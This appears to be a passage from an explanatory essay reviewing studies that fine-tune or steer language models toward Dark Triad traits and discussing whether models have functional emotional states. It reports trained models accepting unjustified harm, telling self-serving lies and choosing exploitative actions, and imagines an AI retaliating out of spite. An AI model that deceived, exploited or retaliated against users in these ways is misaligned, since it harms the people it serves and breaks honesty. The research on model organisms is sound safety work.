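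The link between questionnaire answers and sycophancy weakened sharply when the model did the task in a separate conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may just be staying consistent with them, and an AI at work will not normally have a completed questionnaire in its context.

None of these three studies measured psychopathy, so they don't prove that psychopathy scores are equally uninformative. But psychopathy is also a broad trait, and a model's answers to a few general statements about revenge or danger are unlikely to predict how it will treat a particular supplier. If an agent runs a factory, its payments and letters would be much better evidence of this than its questionnaire answers.

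### Training models to give dark answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer like people high on the Dark Triad, then checked what else changed. They wanted to create "model organisms", systems that researchers deliberately make behave badly to study that behaviour safely.

They first tested 318 people online, aged 19 to 77. The participants took the Short Dark Triad and an empathy questionnaire, judged moral dilemmas, and played games that involved gambling, risk, lying and competition for control of computer resources. The empathy questionnaire has three parts, which measure cognitive empathy, "affective resonance" (compassion and concern), and "affective dissonance" (feeling the opposite of what the situation calls for, mainly pleasure at another person's suffering).

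Lulla and colleagues looked for the measures that best predicted each dark trait in the 277 people with complete results. Psychopathy was the most predictable. A formula based mainly on pleasure at suffering and lack of compassion accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in psychopathy among people whose results they had not used to build it. Cognitive empathy did not help to predict psychopathy. Their formula for narcissism did worse than guessing the average score for everyone, so it gives little support to their conclusion that lying is characteristic of narcissists.

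They also describe affective dissonance as the central link between the three dark traits. In their own analysis of how the traits and the types of empathy are connected, lack of compassion had a higher centrality (1.21, against 1.00 for dissonance). Both seem to matter, but the study is not good evidence that dissonance matters most.

In the second part, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, meaning they trained them further on a small set of examples. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and Llama 3.3 70B. Each example paired a questionnaire statement with the most extreme answer for the trait. There were 36 examples for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, though the OpenAI models got only 44 of the psychopathy examples because the other 20 broke the company's usage rules. A combined set covered all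 three traits, and four more sets trained models towards the opposite answers. This produced 56 fine-tuned models, each of which took the tests five times.

The table gives averages across the seven models. The first five rows use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism | Trained on narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 | 3.36 |
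| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 | 3.81 |
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.44 | 3.60 | 3.69 |
| Affective dissonance (a lower score apparently means more pleasure at suffering) | 4.64 | 2.89 | 2.39 | 3.17 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.63 | 4.16 |
| Accepts harm that has no good justification | 22.3% | 50.2% | 54.0% | 40.3% |
| Accepts harm that serves a greater good | 49.6% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
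| Self-serving lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.62 |

These are large shifts for so little training. The Short Dark Triad shares no statements with the training sets, so the models had not just memorised the answers. The models trained in the opposite direction scored lower on the dark traits than the original models. The empathy results resemble those of people with dark traits, since the models' claimed ability to read emotions stayed level or rose while their claimed concern for others fell.

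The training did not separate the three traits well. Training on Machiavellianism raised the psychopathy score more than training on psychopathy did, and models scored highest on Machiavellianism after all three kinds of training. The models may have learned something more general, such as playing a bad person. The psychopathy training may also have been weaker because the OpenAI models missed 20 of the psychopathy statements.

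The models also had a standing instruction to emulate the traits in their earlier answers, and it described them as research models trained to simulate personality profiles. Lulla and colleagues stress that the training examples contained no instruction to lie or cause harm. But a model that has learned to reject the statement "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" and is then asked to stay in character needs to generalise only a little to lie in a game.

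Most of the tests of behaviour also only collected answers. A model that picks the harmful option in a dilemma has not harmed anyone, and the research on self-reports gives us reason to doubt that it would act the same way in a real task. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had become less useful in general because they had adapted too closely to short answers. The researchers also left out the gambling and risk games, which depend on repeated feedback. Those games came closest to measuring impulsivity, so the study provides much less evidence about recklessness than about callousness.

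### Taking pleasure in suffering

An AI without feelings could not literally have affective dissonance, because it can't take pleasure in anything. If the models in this study feel nothing, the trained ones were wrong to say that they enjoyed other people's pain. The original models, which scored 4.53 out of 5 on compassion and concern, would also have been wrong to report those feelings.

An affectless AI that answered the empathy questionnaire truthfully would deny both feeling concern for people who suffer and enjoying their suffering. Neither the original models nor the trained ones gave this combination of answers. People high on the Dark Triad also typically answer differently, reporting less concern and more enjoyment. In Lulla and colleagues' human sample, psychopathy was more closely related to enjoying suffering than to lacking concern, with weights of 0.31 and 0.13 in the prediction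 formula. These weights are only approximate because enjoyment and lack of concern are themselves related. Still, they suggest that part of what makes people psychopathic is a feeling that an affectless AI would not have.

An AI without feelings could still act like a sadist. Suppose a company trains a character in a horror game by rewarding it for every sign that the player is upset. The character would learn to find out what frightens each player and use that against them, without enjoying it. The reward would reinforce this behaviour, as pleasure does in a human sadist. The company could stop it by changing the reward and retraining the character.

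### Changing traits inside a model

Questionnaires show only what a model writes, but researchers can also examine its internal activity. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, used a method that breaks the activity of Llama 3.3 70B into patterns called features. A feature tends to be active when the text concerns a particular subject or has a particular tone. Researchers can strengthen a feature while the model is running, which they call steering, and see how the output changes.

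To find features related to the Dark Triad, Berg and Lulla had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one. They chose the three features whose activity differed most between the two roles, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they chose three other features only because their labels matched words such as "narcissistic". All the measures in the table run from 1 to 5, and a higher score for pleasure at suffering here means more pleasure.

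| Measure | No steering | Features chosen by activity | Features chosen by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Dark Triad, all three traits | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.96 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.00 |
| Pleasure at suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.93 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| Dark choices in 12 new situations | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 |

With the first set of features, the model described itself as more callous and chose more exploitative actions, such as reporting a colleague's mistake for its own advantage. It still claimed most of its earlier ability to read emotions. With the second set, it described itself as darker but chose the same actions as before.

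Berg and Lulla found that steering changed the model's choices by 0.77 points on a five-point scale. They report this as an effect of 10.62 standard deviations, which would be extremely large in a study of people. The figure is so high because they compared five runs of one model with steering to five without, and repeated runs of the same model hardly differ.

They also found that steering did not make the model more deceptive, and suggested that its safety training had made it especially resistant to lying. The evidence for this is weak. The steered model became much more willing to let someone keep a false belief that benefited the model, which many people would call deceptive. In the game that measured lying, its choices stayed the same even when the researchers told it to be Machiavellian, so the game may not detect changes in its willingness to lie. Fine-tuned models in the earlier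 study lied more in a similar game.

There is better evidence that some dark traits can vary separately. Strengthening the feature for manipulation made the model more exploitative but not more aggressive or callous, while strengthening the feature for acting without consequences increased aggression and callousness. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing psychopathic traits one at a time, though it covers only one model. However, when Berg and Lulla weakened these two features and a third, the model accepted harm in the moral dilemmas more often, not less.

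### Functional states and felt ones

Other researchers have found similar internal patterns, according to Lulla and colleagues. Chen and colleagues (2025) found "persona vectors", directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits, and Wang and colleagues (2025) found features that activate toxic personas. These findings raise the question of whether current AI systems really lack feelings, and the answer depends partly on what the patterns do.

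A model can represent an emotion without being in any emotional state. To continue a story about a jealous husband, it has to keep track of his jealousy, as a novelist does, so a pattern for jealousy inside the model would be no surprise. A functional state also affects the system's own behaviour as an emotion would. If a pattern became active whenever an agent's plans were failing, and made the agent take bigger risks and break more rules, the pattern would work like desperation whether or not the agent felt desperate. A felt state would also involve an experience, such as the unpleasantness of fear.

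Berg and Lulla found that some patterns affect a model's choices as well as its descriptions of character, which makes the patterns functional in a limited sense. But callousness is mostly an absence of concern, so a pattern that makes a model callous is not clearly an emotion. The results also don't indicate that the model felt anything.

A model's statements about its feelings also do not settle whether it has any. Berg and Lulla cite earlier work in which features associated with deception and role-play controlled whether a model's answers included claims of having experiences. Philosophers also disagree about whether a system with all the right functional states would have feelings. If it would, a system with enough of those states would have feelings however mechanical it seemed.

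If functional states are not enough for feeling, current systems may feel nothing and still have states that work like some emotions. For example, an AI might have a state that works like guilt, becoming active after it harms someone and leading it to repair the damage and avoid repeating it. It might also have a state that works like spite and leads it to retaliate against a user who insulted it.
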